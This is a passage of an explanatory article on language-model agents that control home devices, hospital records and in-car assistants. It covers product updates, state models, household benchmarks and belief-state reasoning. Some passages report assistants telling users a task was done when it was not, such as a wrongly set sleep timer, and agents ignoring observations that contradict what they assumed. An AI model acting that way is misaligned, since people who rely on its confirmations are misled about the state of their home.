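# Language-model agents in homes, hospitals and vehicles: safety and governance

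## What are these agents, and what changes when they act in a home, hospital or vehicle?

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses an action, carries it out through other software or a device, and reads the result before it chooses again. Most agents work entirely inside computers, writing code, filling in forms or searching the web. A growing number also control lights, heating and household appliances, and some work on patient records or take requests in cars.

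Homes, hospitals and vehicles had computers in them long before language models arrived. Pervasive computing, or ubiquitous computing, is computing built into everyday objects and rooms, where it senses and acts largely in the background. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, set out the idea in a 1991 essay. *The Computer for the 21st Century* argued that the most profound technologies disappear into daily life. Weiser expected a single room to hold many small networked computers, which people would use without thinking.

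Most automated homes have run on fixed rules, which trigger a set action when a particular event happens and certain conditions hold. Google calls the triggering event a "starter" in Google Home, its platform for household devices, and in March it added new ones, such as the arming of a security system (Google, 2026). A rule like this does the same thing every time and its owner can read it in advance, but it cannot adapt to anything its owner did not foresee. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* gives the example of a bedtime routine that locks the doors, adjusts the thermostat and turns off the lights regardless of what is happening in the house. An agent could first check whether the outside lights are still on or the thermostat has an unusual setting, and then deal only with what needs attention.

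*Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025), a survey of agents in pervasive computing, starts from an older definition of an agent as a system that sits in an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time so as to affect what it will sense later. A system that controls heating fits this definition well, since a command it sends now changes the temperature it reads an hour later. The survey divides a typical language-model agent into four modules. A profile sets the model's role, such as household assistant. A memory stores past observations and actions, a planning module breaks a goal into steps, and an action module turns the chosen step into a reply or a command. The memory has to be separate because a language model retains nothing from one exchange to the next, so the surrounding software must supply the relevant history again each time.

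### One request, from microphone to thermostat

Suppose someone says "the bedroom is too warm" to a smart speaker in the hall. The speaker picks up the sound, and software converts it into input for the model. Errors can occur even at this stage. Early users of Alexa+, Amazon's language-model assistant, complained that it had trouble hearing them and responded slowly, according to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*.

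The model then has to work out what the speaker wants from a sentence that contains no command. Current products treat such remarks as requests. According to Amazon's help page *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, customers can say "It's dark in this room" and Alexa will adjust the lights. For a hot room, Alexa+ can turn on the air conditioner, as Shivam reported in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*. In January, turning down the radiator would probably be better. The right action depends on the environment state, meaning the facts about the place that matter to the task, such as the season, the devices in the room and whether the heating is on.

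The model must also decide which bedroom the speaker means. Before an update in November 2026, Gemini for Home, Google's household assistant, could choose the wrong room or say it couldn't help, according to ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer*. It is now supposed to ask a short question, such as "which bedroom?", when several devices match. Google gave no figures for the improvement, ID.nl noted, so it is hard to know how often the assistant still guesses.

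After choosing an action, the model writes a tool call. A tool is a function that another program makes available to the model, and a tool call is a short structured message that names the function and supplies its values. For example, a call might contain the bedroom thermostat's identifier, the instruction to set a temperature, and the number 19. The model may mistakenly give the identifier of another room's thermostat, call a function that the thermostat lacks, or send 66, meaning Fahrenheit, to a system that works in Celsius.

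The call goes to a platform such as Google Home or Alexa, which stores a list of the devices in the house and how to reach each one. The platform sends some commands through the device maker's servers and others over the home network. To set up a local path, Google's software scans the network for devices and compares each one's identifier with a list from the maker's servers. A failed server, a dropped connection or an out-of-date list can stop the command at this stage. The platform is also a natural place for software with fixed rules that blocks certain commands, whatever the model outputs.

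If the command arrives, the thermostat stores the new setting and operates an actuator, a component that changes the physical world on command, here a valve or a heater. The bedroom may stay warm even though the thermostat carries out the command, because the valve sticks or heat is coming from an oven in the next room.

Finally, the platform returns a result and the model turns it into a spoken confirmation. "Done" usually means that the platform or the device accepted the command, since the room will take much longer to cool. Sometimes even that is untrue. GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026) lists among the November fixes rare cases in which Gemini had not set a sleep timer for music correctly, an error that a user who has just fallen asleep is unlikely to notice. Follow-up commands can also fail, because the system can interpret "turn it back up" only if it has kept track of what "it"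 was. Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) reported that an update of 25 November addressed Gemini's failures on requests like "turn them on again" after a command to switch off the lights in a room.

Errors early in this chain are awkward because every later step can still work perfectly. If the model picks the wrong bedroom, the platform finds that room's thermostat, the thermostat responds correctly, and the assistant accurately reports that it has turned the heating down. The person in the warm room hears a success message, while someone in another bedroom gets cold.

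### What is in use in late 2026

Amazon began releasing Alexa+ in March 2025. It runs on language models from Anthropic and Amazon, which work through "experts", Amazon's term for bundles of software, instructions and connections to outside services that each handle a particular type of task. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) reports that customers who upgrade use their smart-home devices nearly 50% more in the first month and set up twice as many routines. These figures measure use, not how often Alexa+ picks the right device. A Consumer Reports reviewer who lived with the assistant found it a big step forward for controlling a smart home, with occasional glitches.

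Google launched Gemini for Home in early access in October 2025 to replace the older Google Assistant, and the voice assistant was still in early access in November 2026. Its most significant addition for safety may be automations triggered by what a camera sees. According to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*, the user describes an event in ordinary words and chooses which cameras to use, and the routine runs when Gemini recognises the event. The response can be fixed, as in an older rule-based automation, but the trigger is now a model's judgement about a picture. It would be a fair test to see whether the model can distinguish glass breaking on the kitchen floor from glass breaking in a film on television.

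Other companies' agents can now reach household devices too, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, data and devices. In September 2026 Google opened one such connection, Home MCP, to agents such as Claude and OpenClaw, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*. Subscribers to Google's most expensive home plan in the United States got it first, and door locks stayed off limits. The agents can list the devices in a house, read their current state and history, and operate many of them. GoogleWatchBlog reports that in November they gained the ability to create and change automations. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude and other AI* quotes Google's warning that connecting an agent this way can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior". Home Assistant,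 an open-source platform that many enthusiasts run on their own hardware, offers a similar connection. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, ChatGPT or Claude can use it to control devices and see the current state of the home.

Agents in hospitals and cars have different kinds of access. Microsoft sells hospitals Dragon Copilot, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. Its output goes into a record, but a wrong entry can still lead to physical harm if someone relies on it when treating the patient. In cars, AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant* says that customers can speak to Alexa+ from the driver's seat to control smart-home products or order a delivery. Whether the assistant can also control the car's windows, climate or driving functions depends on what the carmaker's software exposes to it.

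### Six differences from an agent that works only on a computer

An agent in a house works under partial observability, meaning that its observations do not fully determine the state of its environment, whereas an agent editing a spreadsheet can usually read every cell. It knows the bedroom only through one or two sensors, and a sensor reading gives it less information than a line of text. Baris, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundation Models for CPS-IoT* that sensor data are samples of a continuous physical signal and depend on the sensor's location, orientation and sampling rate. A thermometer in direct sunlight will show a warm bedroom even while the person in bed by an open window shivers. If that window has no sensor, the agent has no direct way to find out that it is open.

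Physical effects are also harder to undo. In Amazon's own example of what Alexa+ can do, the assistant has to choose from a washing machine's 30 cycle options for a child's football shirt with a cold-wash label, and it selects a cold cycle with an extra rinse. If it had chosen a hot cycle and shrunk the shirt, no later command could have reversed the damage. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, since an agent on a computer can also send an email or a payment that nobody can recall. But programmers can often restore an earlier version from a backup, which isn't possible after a floor has flooded or a drug dose has entered a patient.

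A coding assistant typically takes instructions from one person, whereas an agent in a home or vehicle may serve several people at once. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, everyone in the home can use the assistant once someone has opted in. Two people who share a bedroom may disagree about whether it is too warm, but whichever command the agent follows affects them both. The same is true of a driver and a passenger who share a car's cabin. Shivam notes that Alexa+ can recognise members of a household and take their habits into account, which helps it work out who spoke but does not settle whose comfort should take priority.

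These agents can sense or affect bystanders, meaning people who neither installed the agent nor give it commands. Android Authority observed that Gemini for Home can answer a question about "the nanny" only if it can identify her. The feature therefore becomes more useful to the family as the system holds more information about an employee who may never have agreed to it. A courier who leaves a parcel in front of a camera can start a routine inside the house without knowing that the routine exists. Patients in neighbouring beds would be bystanders to any agent that listens on a hospital ward.

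Household agents also keep working when nobody is talking to them. Amazon's bedside clock, the Echo Time, monitors sleep and wakes its owner during lighter sleep near the alarm time, according to Business Today's *Amazon launches 5 new Alexa devices with AI upgrades, including smart clock*. Automations written by agents last even longer. An outside agent connected to Google Home can set up a rule that dims the lights every evening, and the rule stays in force after the conversation ends. As of November, the agent can switch off such a rule but cannot delete it, so a person has to open the app to remove it. An error in a rule for a holiday house might go unnoticed for months in winter, whereas an error in a chat reply tends to reach its reader within seconds.

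Finally, the devices come from many makers. The first companies to use Amazon's new connection kit include Bosch, Whirlpool, iRobot, Yale Home and PetSafe, which make very different products. An industry standard called Matter lets devices from different brands work together, and MCP lets an agent reach them through a platform, but neither guarantees that a setting with the same name means the same thing on two companies' heaters. This variety also makes testing harder. Baris and colleagues note that earlier machine-learning systems often depended on particular sensor placements and configurations, which differ between installations. Good results in one house are therefore weak evidence of how well a system will work in another. A house may also have more than one agent. Gemini and an outside agent can both reach the same thermostat by different routes, and one could undo what the other has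 just done.

### Fixed devices and mobile robots

All of the agents described so far act through devices that stay where someone installed them or that run their own narrow program. A robot vacuum cleaner is a borderline case because it moves around the home, but the assistant only tells it to start, and the vacuum's own software steers it around the furniture. With a general-purpose household robot, the model's plan would determine what the machine picks up, where it carries it and what it puts in the oven. A robot with an arm can make many more kinds of mistakes than a thermostat because it can misuse anything within reach.

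The distinction affects how well the available evidence applies to current products. In much of the published testing of household safety, a model receives a task and directs a simulated robot around a virtual kitchen. These tests can show whether a model notices that a plan is dangerous, such as one that puts metal in a microwave. That skill also matters for an agent that controls a real microwave through an app. But the tests provide much less evidence about misheard speech, wrong device identifiers or confirmations sent before anything has happened, which are more likely problems with the products people have at home now.

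## How does an agent know what state its surroundings are in?

An agent in a home learns most of what it knows about the place from a record called a state model. The platform's record lists each device, its room and the latest values it has reported, and the agent checks this record before it acts. In a hospital, the patient record serves a similar purpose.

An agent may be wrong about the state of a home because the record of that state is incorrect, or because the agent misreads a correct record. Published tests mostly measure how well agents use a correct record, because they use simulated homes, where the record can't differ from the home's actual state.

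### What the record contains

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of household agents from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, sets out the state model as a formula. At turn t, the home is

H(t) = (R, D, φ, X(t), S)

R is the set of rooms and D is the set of devices. The map φ (phi) assigns each device to a room. X(t) holds the attributes that change, such as whether a lamp is on. S lists the services of each device, meaning the operations that an agent can call and the values that each operation accepts. An action a names a device, one of its services and any values the service needs. The software then works out the next state:

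H(t+1) = T(H(t), a)

T is simply the rule that turns the current state and an action into the next state.

Suppose a home has a bedroom with an air conditioner and a lamp, and a hall with another lamp. Someone says "cool the bedroom to 21 degrees". The agent uses φ to find the air conditioner in the bedroom, X to see that it is off, and S to see that it accepts targets between 18 and 30 degrees. The agent therefore needs to take two actions: turn the air conditioner on and set its target to 21 degrees.

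| Attribute | H(0) | H(1), after "turn on" | H(2), after "set target to 21" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner power | off | on | on |
| Air conditioner target | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Bedroom lamp | on | on | on |
| Hall lamp | on | on | on |

HomeEnv, the simulator behind SMH-Bench, checks each action before applying it. If the agent had tried to set the temperature to 35 degrees, HomeEnv would have rejected the call and left the home unchanged. To pass a task like this one, the agent must set the right attributes to the right values and change nothing else. An agent that cooled the bedroom but also switched off the hall lamp would fail.

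The map from devices to rooms gets little attention, but errors in it can make an agent act on the wrong devices even when it understands the command. According to Elbalad News' *تحديث من جوجل يعالج أبرز مشكلات Gemini مع أجهزة Google Home*, which relays a report by Android Police, Gemini for Home sometimes included devices with no assigned room when early users gave a command meant for one room. For some users, "turn off all the lights" also affected lights in a second home. Google has since limited that command to the current home, and "turn off the kitchen" now affects only the lights there.

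### What the record leaves out

By H(2), the record shows an air conditioner set to 21 degrees, but the bedroom may still be at 27. HomeEnv's service for setting a target temperature only overwrites the stored target. A thermometer in the room would add a measured temperature to the record, and the agent would have to wait and read it again to check whether the cooling had worked.

The record contains little information about people. A presence sensor in HomeEnv detects only whether someone is in a room. This is enough for a rule that turns off the lights in empty rooms, but it doesn't show whether the person is asleep or ill. D contains only connected devices, so the agent also has no entry for a towel drying over a heater or a pan left on an old gas hob.

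After a manual change, the record can look complete but be wrong. If someone switches a smart lamp off at the wall, the lamp loses power and cannot report that it is off. The record may show it as on until the platform detects that the lamp is not responding.

A late or missing report can also leave an agent with a wrong picture of its surroundings. In HomeEnv, a simulated home, each attribute has a name, a description, a type, a value and, where relevant, limits and a unit, but no field for when the value was last reported or how far to trust it. HomeEnv doesn't need one because its values are true by construction. In a real house, a record that the front door is locked is much less reliable if the lock last reported eight hours ago, before the Wi-Fi failed.

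Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, created 50 test cases for agents working in Home Assistant, covering problems such as power failures, sensors that disagree, broken connections to a device maker's service, and networks split into parts that can't reach each other. They found that agents that reasoned, acted and observed in a repeating loop showed promise at responding to failures. This result is encouraging, but the set of cases is small. Another language model drafted the cases, and the researchers checked them by hand.

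### Simulating slow changes

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which commands take time to work. The simulator follows the Matter standard, which includes a data model, a shared way of describing what a device is and what it can do. Matter describes each type of device through "clusters", or groups of related capabilities. Each cluster has attributes to read and, often, commands to send. SimuHome's air conditioner has clusters for power, fan control and the thermostat. The thermostat cluster lists the measured temperature separately from the cooling target, so an agent can see the gap between them.

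SimuHome covers 17 types of device and moves time forward in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step n, it updates the temperature, humidity and dust level of a room in two stages. With x standing for any one of these quantities, the equations are:

x̃(n+1) = x(n) + Σ Δxᵢ(n)

x(n+1) = x̃(n+1) + α Δt (b − x̃(n+1))

The first line adds up the effects of all the devices in the room, so two air conditioners cool it faster than one. The second line pulls the result back towards a baseline, b, where the room settles when no device is acting on it. Δt is the length of the step and α sets the strength of the pull.

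For temperature, α is 0.0002 per second. If the air conditioner switches off when the bedroom is four degrees below its baseline, the room will still be two degrees below it about 58 minutes later. For humidity, α is 0.01, which halves the gap in about 70 seconds, faster than most real bathrooms dry out after a shower. Seo and colleagues present the equations as a simplified model for testing agents and do not claim that they are physically accurate. For example, an open window has no effect on cooling in SimuHome, although they explain how to add one.

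Even this rough physics affects what an agent should infer. If it reads the temperature one second after turning on the air conditioner, it will get almost the same number as before, but it should not conclude that the command failed. Revising such conclusions when new readings arrive is a separate problem.

Delays can also distort test results. In SimuHome, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often told lamps to brighten over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes. The test checked the brightness straight away. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, the model's success rate on indirect requests rose from 44% to 62%.

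### How well agents use a correct record

SMH-Bench contains 1,100 tasks in seven categories, from simple commands to questions about the home. GPT-5 wrote the instructions and reference answers, the simulator checked that the answers worked, and human annotators reviewed the remaining tasks. The smallest homes have 5.5 rooms and 5.5 devices on average, while the largest has 31 rooms and 135 devices. HomeEnv scores changes to the home by comparing device states. GPT-5 judges answers and clarifying questions, and it agreed with human experts in 98% of 200 sampled cases.

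The researchers ran 13 models in two settings. In "Direct Reasoning", the model receives the entire state model in its prompt and must answer in one go. In the "Environment-Interactive Agent" setting, it starts with only a list of rooms and devices. It has to query the home for current values and available services, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The second setting is closer to a real agent working under partial observability. The table gives success rates in percent, with Direct Reasoning labelled "full record" and the interactive setting labelled "queries".

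| Model | All tasks, full record | All tasks, queries | Automation, full record | Automation, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.5 | 85.2 | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 76.7 | 84.1 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 65.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 64.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 74.2 | 75.6 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
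| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 68.6 | 75.3 | 45.3 | 50.7 |
| GLM-5 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.6 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2 | 64.3 | 25.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.9 | 56.5 | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro had the best overall score, 85.2% when it could query the home, but it scored only 64.0% on automation. These tasks require a rule that runs later, such as "every day at 2 p.m., if the kitchen is above 35 degrees, start the vacuum". The agent must write both the trigger and the actions in a formal notation, and an error in either fails the task. No model scored above 70.7% on automation in either setting.

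Querying helped most with vague requests. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3% on these, since it could look up what was in the room before deciding whether to ask the user a question. But seven of the 13 models did worse on automation when they had to query. *SMH-Bench* suggests that errors have more chances to build up over a longer chain of steps. In one failed task, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever someone walked by. The model repeatedly inspected the sensors, asked the user to confirm which ones were available, and never created the rule.

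Every model did worse in larger homes. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on queries fell from 90.2% in the small homes to 78.6% in the largest one. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on commands involving several devices or conditions fell much further, from 80.8% to 14.0%. However, all the tasks at the largest size take place in the same 135-device house, so some of the drop could come from peculiarities of that house.

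### Why scheduling is the hardest part

Seo and colleagues found the same weakness with a different method. They gave 18 models, two of them fine-tuned variants of others in the group, 600 tasks in SimuHome. Half of the tasks were possible, and the other half contained a problem that the agent had to notice and explain. On the possible tasks, GPT-5.1, the strongest model overall, answered every question about the state of the home correctly and succeeded on 86% of direct commands. It scored 60% when it had to schedule an action for a set time, 72% when the action depended on another device finishing, and 56% when it had to coordinate two appliances, such as a washer and a dishwasher that should finish together. There were only 50 tasks of each type, so small differences between these figures mean little.

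Feedback is part of the explanation. An agent that sends an invalid command to a lamp gets an error message immediately and can try again. Across the four models the researchers examined for this, more than 40% of successes on direct commands included such a recovery. SimuHome's scheduling tool, by contrast, confirms only that it has stored the plan, and the agent receives no error if a command later fails. Seo and colleagues chose this design because devices on real platforms can also change between the time a command is scheduled and the time it runs.

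They then tested how much the missing feedback mattered. When they told the agent to review its own schedule before and after it ran, it recovered from at most 18.5% of its errors on tasks tied to another device, and from none on coordinated tasks. When the system reported each failure immediately, recovery rose to between 55% and 67%. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit because such reliable reports can't be guaranteed in real homes. Even with immediate reports, the agent failed to recover from at least a third of its errors, which suggests that missing feedback is only part of the problem. The models also miscalculated times and chose the wrong devices or commands.

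More reasoning helped but took longer. GPT-5.1 took over 100 seconds on the most demanding tasks, whereas GPT-4.1 took no more than about 30. Few people would wait 100 seconds for a kitchen light to turn on, but two minutes could be reasonable for writing a rule that takes effect next week.

SimuHome's speeded-up clock offers a possible remedy. An agent could run a planned routine in simulation and check that it worked before running it in the real home. This would catch a mistaken finishing time for the dishwasher, but not a problem the simulator leaves out, such as a cold draught from an open window.

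### Requests for things that are not there

A state model should also let an agent recognise an impossible request. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) was an early large-scale test of this, with more than 170,000 instructions across 100 virtual homes. Some instructions named a device that was not in the room or a function that the device lacked. The prompt listed every device's state and supported operations, so the model had all the information it needed to report an error.

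GPT-4o, one of the leading models in the study, correctly rejected 79.1% of single invalid instructions. When a request combined several instructions and all were invalid, it got none of the 97 test cases entirely right. It often caught some of the errors, however, and its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 55.2 out of 100. With four worked examples in the prompt, its success rate on these requests rose from 0% to 61.9%. Requests that mixed valid and invalid instructions remained difficult for all 13 models. The best result was 38.5%, from o3-mini with examples.

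GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake, in one case rejecting a request to set the bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. It had read the record correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, since an agent can turn on a lamp that is off. Roughly a third of the errors had little to do with the home; they were answers in the wrong format, such as a mode name inside unwanted quotation marks.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. In SimuHome, GPT-5.1 correctly handled 92% of requests to control a missing device, but it could query the room first, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same skill. In 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested newer models, including GPT-5-mini, on the mixed requests and found that agents working in a loop did little better than models tuned on examples.

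### Faults reported from real homes

Gemini for Home users have reported some of the same problems. ChannelNews' *Google's Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) describes complaints about alarms, automations and device control in Google's community forum and on Reddit. Some users said tasks that had worked reliably with the older Google Assistant had become inconsistent. A Google executive had told the community in June that the team's work was still in progress.

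Several of the fixes that followed involved alarms. Google promised better speed and accuracy for alarms and timers in its June changelog, reproduced in Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Just Got Massive Updates* (2026). In September, Google fixed problems with setting alarms, according to Oberoi's *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (2026) and Schoon's *Google Home update fixes alarms, improves media & smart home voice controls* (2026). A November update made alarms and timers faster, according to Keverenge's *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (2026). An alarm resembles a scheduled command in SimuHome because the assistant can confirm it in the evening, but the user may not discover a mistake until morning.

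Other fixes concerned what the system hears and sees. According to *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026), Google addressed a fault in October in which Gemini reported misunderstanding commands that nobody had given. Keverenge lists November fixes for older cameras with failed live video or missing event images. T3's *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* also mentions fewer "couldn't play video" errors. When a camera fails to deliver its picture, both the user and the assistant lack evidence about the room.

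T3 reports that the same round of fixes dealt with Gemini losing track of follow-ups such as "turn them back on". SMH-Bench includes tasks in which a command depends on earlier turns of the conversation. Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded on 88.5% of them when it could query the home.

The benchmark supplied its own instructions and tools to the model, whereas Gemini for Home relies on Google's software and each customer's devices. The benchmark results are therefore not failure rates for products like this one, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's 85.2% does not mean that Gemini for Home fails 15% of the time.

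The average score also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. SMH-Bench has 50 tasks in each of its 22 subcategories, while a household might ask for lights twenty times a day and set up an automation twice a year. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 94.0% on simple commands when it could query the home. If a household made 95 simple requests for every five automations, the model's average across the two kinds of task would be 92.5%. With equal numbers of each, it would be 79.0%.

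The real rate could also be lower or higher for reasons that reweighting can't correct. Misheard commands and devices dropping off the network would increase failures, but users can repeat or correct a command that went wrong. The benchmarks also give the same weight to a lamp at the wrong brightness as to an unlocked door, and they check whether the home reached the requested state but not whether that state was safe.

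The complaints and changelogs can't establish how often commands fail in everyday use, because they don't count the commands that worked. Three rounds of alarm fixes in six months show that alarms needed attention, but the fault could have affected one user in ten or one in ten thousand. To make a failure rate possible to calculate, Google or Amazon would need to publish results for a representative sample of requests, checked against what happened in the room and not just against the assistant's report that it had finished.

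## What does an agent believe, and what happens when the belief is wrong?

Suppose a bedroom motion sensor has detected nothing for twenty minutes, and an agent has to decide whether to turn off the heating there. The home's record of no motion is correct, but someone may be asleep in the bed. The agent has to estimate whether the room is occupied, which the record doesn't show, and that estimate is its belief.

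A belief here is a program's estimate of the state of its environment, either stored explicitly or revealed by its answers and actions. A heating controller that stores 0.3 as the probability that someone is in the bedroom has a belief in this sense. This definition leaves open whether a language model has a mind or understands what a bedroom is.

### Estimating a hidden state

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and on nothing earlier. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write a POMDP as

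(S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, μ₀)

For the bedroom, S is the set of possible states, "occupied" and "empty". A is the set of actions, such as turning off the heating or reading a sensor, and O is the set of observations the agent can receive. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the state becomes s′ after action a in state s. In SMH-Bench's simulated homes, the corresponding rule always gave a single next state, but in the bedroom people can walk in and out whatever the agent does. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a leads to state s′, which describes how reliable the sensors are. R gives the reward or penalty for each action in each state, γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less, and μ₀ (mu) gives the probability of each state at the start.

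The belief b gives every state a probability. After an action a and an observation o, two steps update it:

b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over all states s

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / N

The first step predicts the current state, allowing for whatever may have changed since the last estimate. The second corrects that prediction by raising the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowering the rest. Dividing by N, the sum of the top line over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

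A belief computed this way keeps everything in the agent's history that matters for choosing the best action, so the agent could delete its log of past readings and decide just as well.

### Is anyone in the bedroom?

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the bedroom is occupied 30% of the time at this hour. The motion sensor reports nothing in 98% of empty periods and, because sleepers lie still, in 60% of occupied ones. After a report of no motion, the probability that someone is there is

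0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.866 ≈ 0.21

Although the room is probably empty, the right action also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Say that switching off the heating on an occupant carries a loss of 50 and heating an empty room carries a loss of 2. If p is the probability that the room is occupied, switching off has an expected loss of 50p, and leaving the heating on has an expected loss of 2(1 − p). Switching off has the lower expected loss only when p is below 2/52, or about 0.038. At 0.21, the agent should leave the heating on.

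A sensor under the mattress could change the decision. Suppose it reads "empty" in 5% of occupied periods and 97% of empty ones. An "empty" reading brings the probability down to

0.208 × 0.05 / (0.208 × 0.05 + 0.792 × 0.97) ≈ 0.013

This is below the threshold, so the agent can switch off the heating, but the result won't stay valid for long. If an empty bedroom has a 10% chance of becoming occupied over the next hour, and an occupied one has a 20% chance of becoming empty, the prediction step alone raises the probability of occupancy to 0.11.

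| What the agent has to go on | Probability occupied | Expected cost, heating off | Expected cost, heating on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern for the hour | 0.30 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| No motion | 0.21 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| No motion and bed sensor "empty" | 0.013 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| The same readings, one hour old | 0.11 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Reading the motion sensor again would not have replaced the bed sensor. If the agent read it five times, a minute apart, and treated each report of no motion as fresh evidence, the calculated probability would fall to 0.036 and the agent would switch off the heating. But someone who is lying still at 2:00 is very likely to be lying still at 2:01. If the 60% are all sound sleepers, the sensor will report no motion for them every time, and the true probability will stay above 0.2 however often the agent checks.

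The error occurs because the only available states are "occupied" and "empty", so the calculation can't take into account that an occupant who was asleep a minute ago is probably still asleep. Splitting "occupied" into "asleep" and "awake" would fix it. The bed sensor helps because it fails for different reasons. A sleeper who doesn't move still presses on the mattress. But the calculation treats the two sensors' failures as independent, and both would miss a person dozing in an armchair.

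The same arithmetic gives the value of checking. After the first report of no motion, leaving the heating on has an expected loss of 1.58. If the agent reads the bed sensor first and then takes the option with the lower expected loss, the figure is 0.57. The reading is worth about 1.0, so the agent should take it if the loss from delay or battery use is less than that. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, call such actions epistemic, meaning that their main purpose is to reduce uncertainty. Their example is a car about to change lanes. If the software only simulates the manoeuvre, the simulation may leave the blind spot empty, and the change will look safe. An explicit estimate that the blind spot is unknown gives the software a reason to check first.

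### Beliefs inferred from a transcript

Most language-model agents don't do this arithmetic. ReAct, a common design that alternates reasoning with action, gives the model a growing transcript of its actions and observations. The model has to work out the state of the home from this transcript again at every step, and it doesn't write down probabilities unless the software prompts it to.

In principle this loses nothing, because the transcript contains all the evidence. Chattopadhayay and Halder object that a model responds to the wording of a transcript as well as to its content. It may therefore choose different actions for two transcripts that support the same belief but differ in order, length or formatting. This could matter in the bedroom, where twenty log entries reading "no motion" add little evidence beyond the first but take up twenty times as much space in the text that the model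 reads.

An implicit belief is also hard to inspect. If the agent turns off the heating while someone is asleep in the room, its owner can't easily tell whether the model inferred that the room was empty or never assessed whether anyone was there.

### When an observation fails to change the belief

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) developed a way to examine these implicit beliefs. They used ALFWorld, a household simulator in which an agent types commands and reads a description of the result. They noticed that agents often received a relevant observation and then reasoned as if they had not. In one case, an agent looking for a knife read that there was a knife on a table, concluded that it still needed to find one, and searched elsewhere. They report that this neglect of observations was the main failure in unsuccessful runs.

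Their method adds a yes/no question to the end of the transcript, such as whether the key is in the box. It then reads the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. With ℓ for a score, h for the transcript and q for the question, the measure is

β(h, q) = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

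Subtracting the second bracket, which uses an empty transcript, removes any bias toward "yes" or "no" that comes from the question's wording. Wang and colleagues then multiply β by +1 if the true answer is "yes" and by −1 if it is "no", so a positive result always means a correct belief.

Suppose there is a knife on the table and the question is whether there is one. In this invented example, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 3.5 with the full transcript, a difference of −1.5. With no transcript, the difference is −0.5. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a β of −1.0. The negative value means the agent believes the answer is "no", which is wrong.

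Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases of neglect from agents trained on example solutions or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. They asked the question at three points. Before the action that produced the crucial observation, the measure was close to zero, so the agents had no firm belief either way. After the action, but before its result arrived, the agents held a strong and incorrect belief. The observation then moved the measure slightly in the right direction, but it stayed negative, meaning the belief was still wrong. The researchers call this failure to update "belief inertia".

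The timing in this result suggests that the agents decided what the outcome was as soon as they acted, before they had any evidence. A household agent with the same fault might send a command to close a valve, assume that the valve had closed, and then ignore a reading that showed water still flowing.

The 100 cases can't show how common belief inertia is, because the researchers chose cases that contained neglect. That selection also makes the errors in the final measurements less surprising. An agent's answer to an added question may not reflect what drove its next action, although Wang and colleagues report that their measurements correlated with the agents' behaviour.

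They then tested whether correcting the belief would correct the behaviour by adding a description of the true state to the end of the transcript in the same cases. The measure became positive and the agents completed more of the tasks, so they could use the fact when someone stated it plainly. The result is weaker evidence that the stale belief was the only obstacle, because the description may contain more than the one observation the agent had overlooked.

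### Making the agent check its expectations

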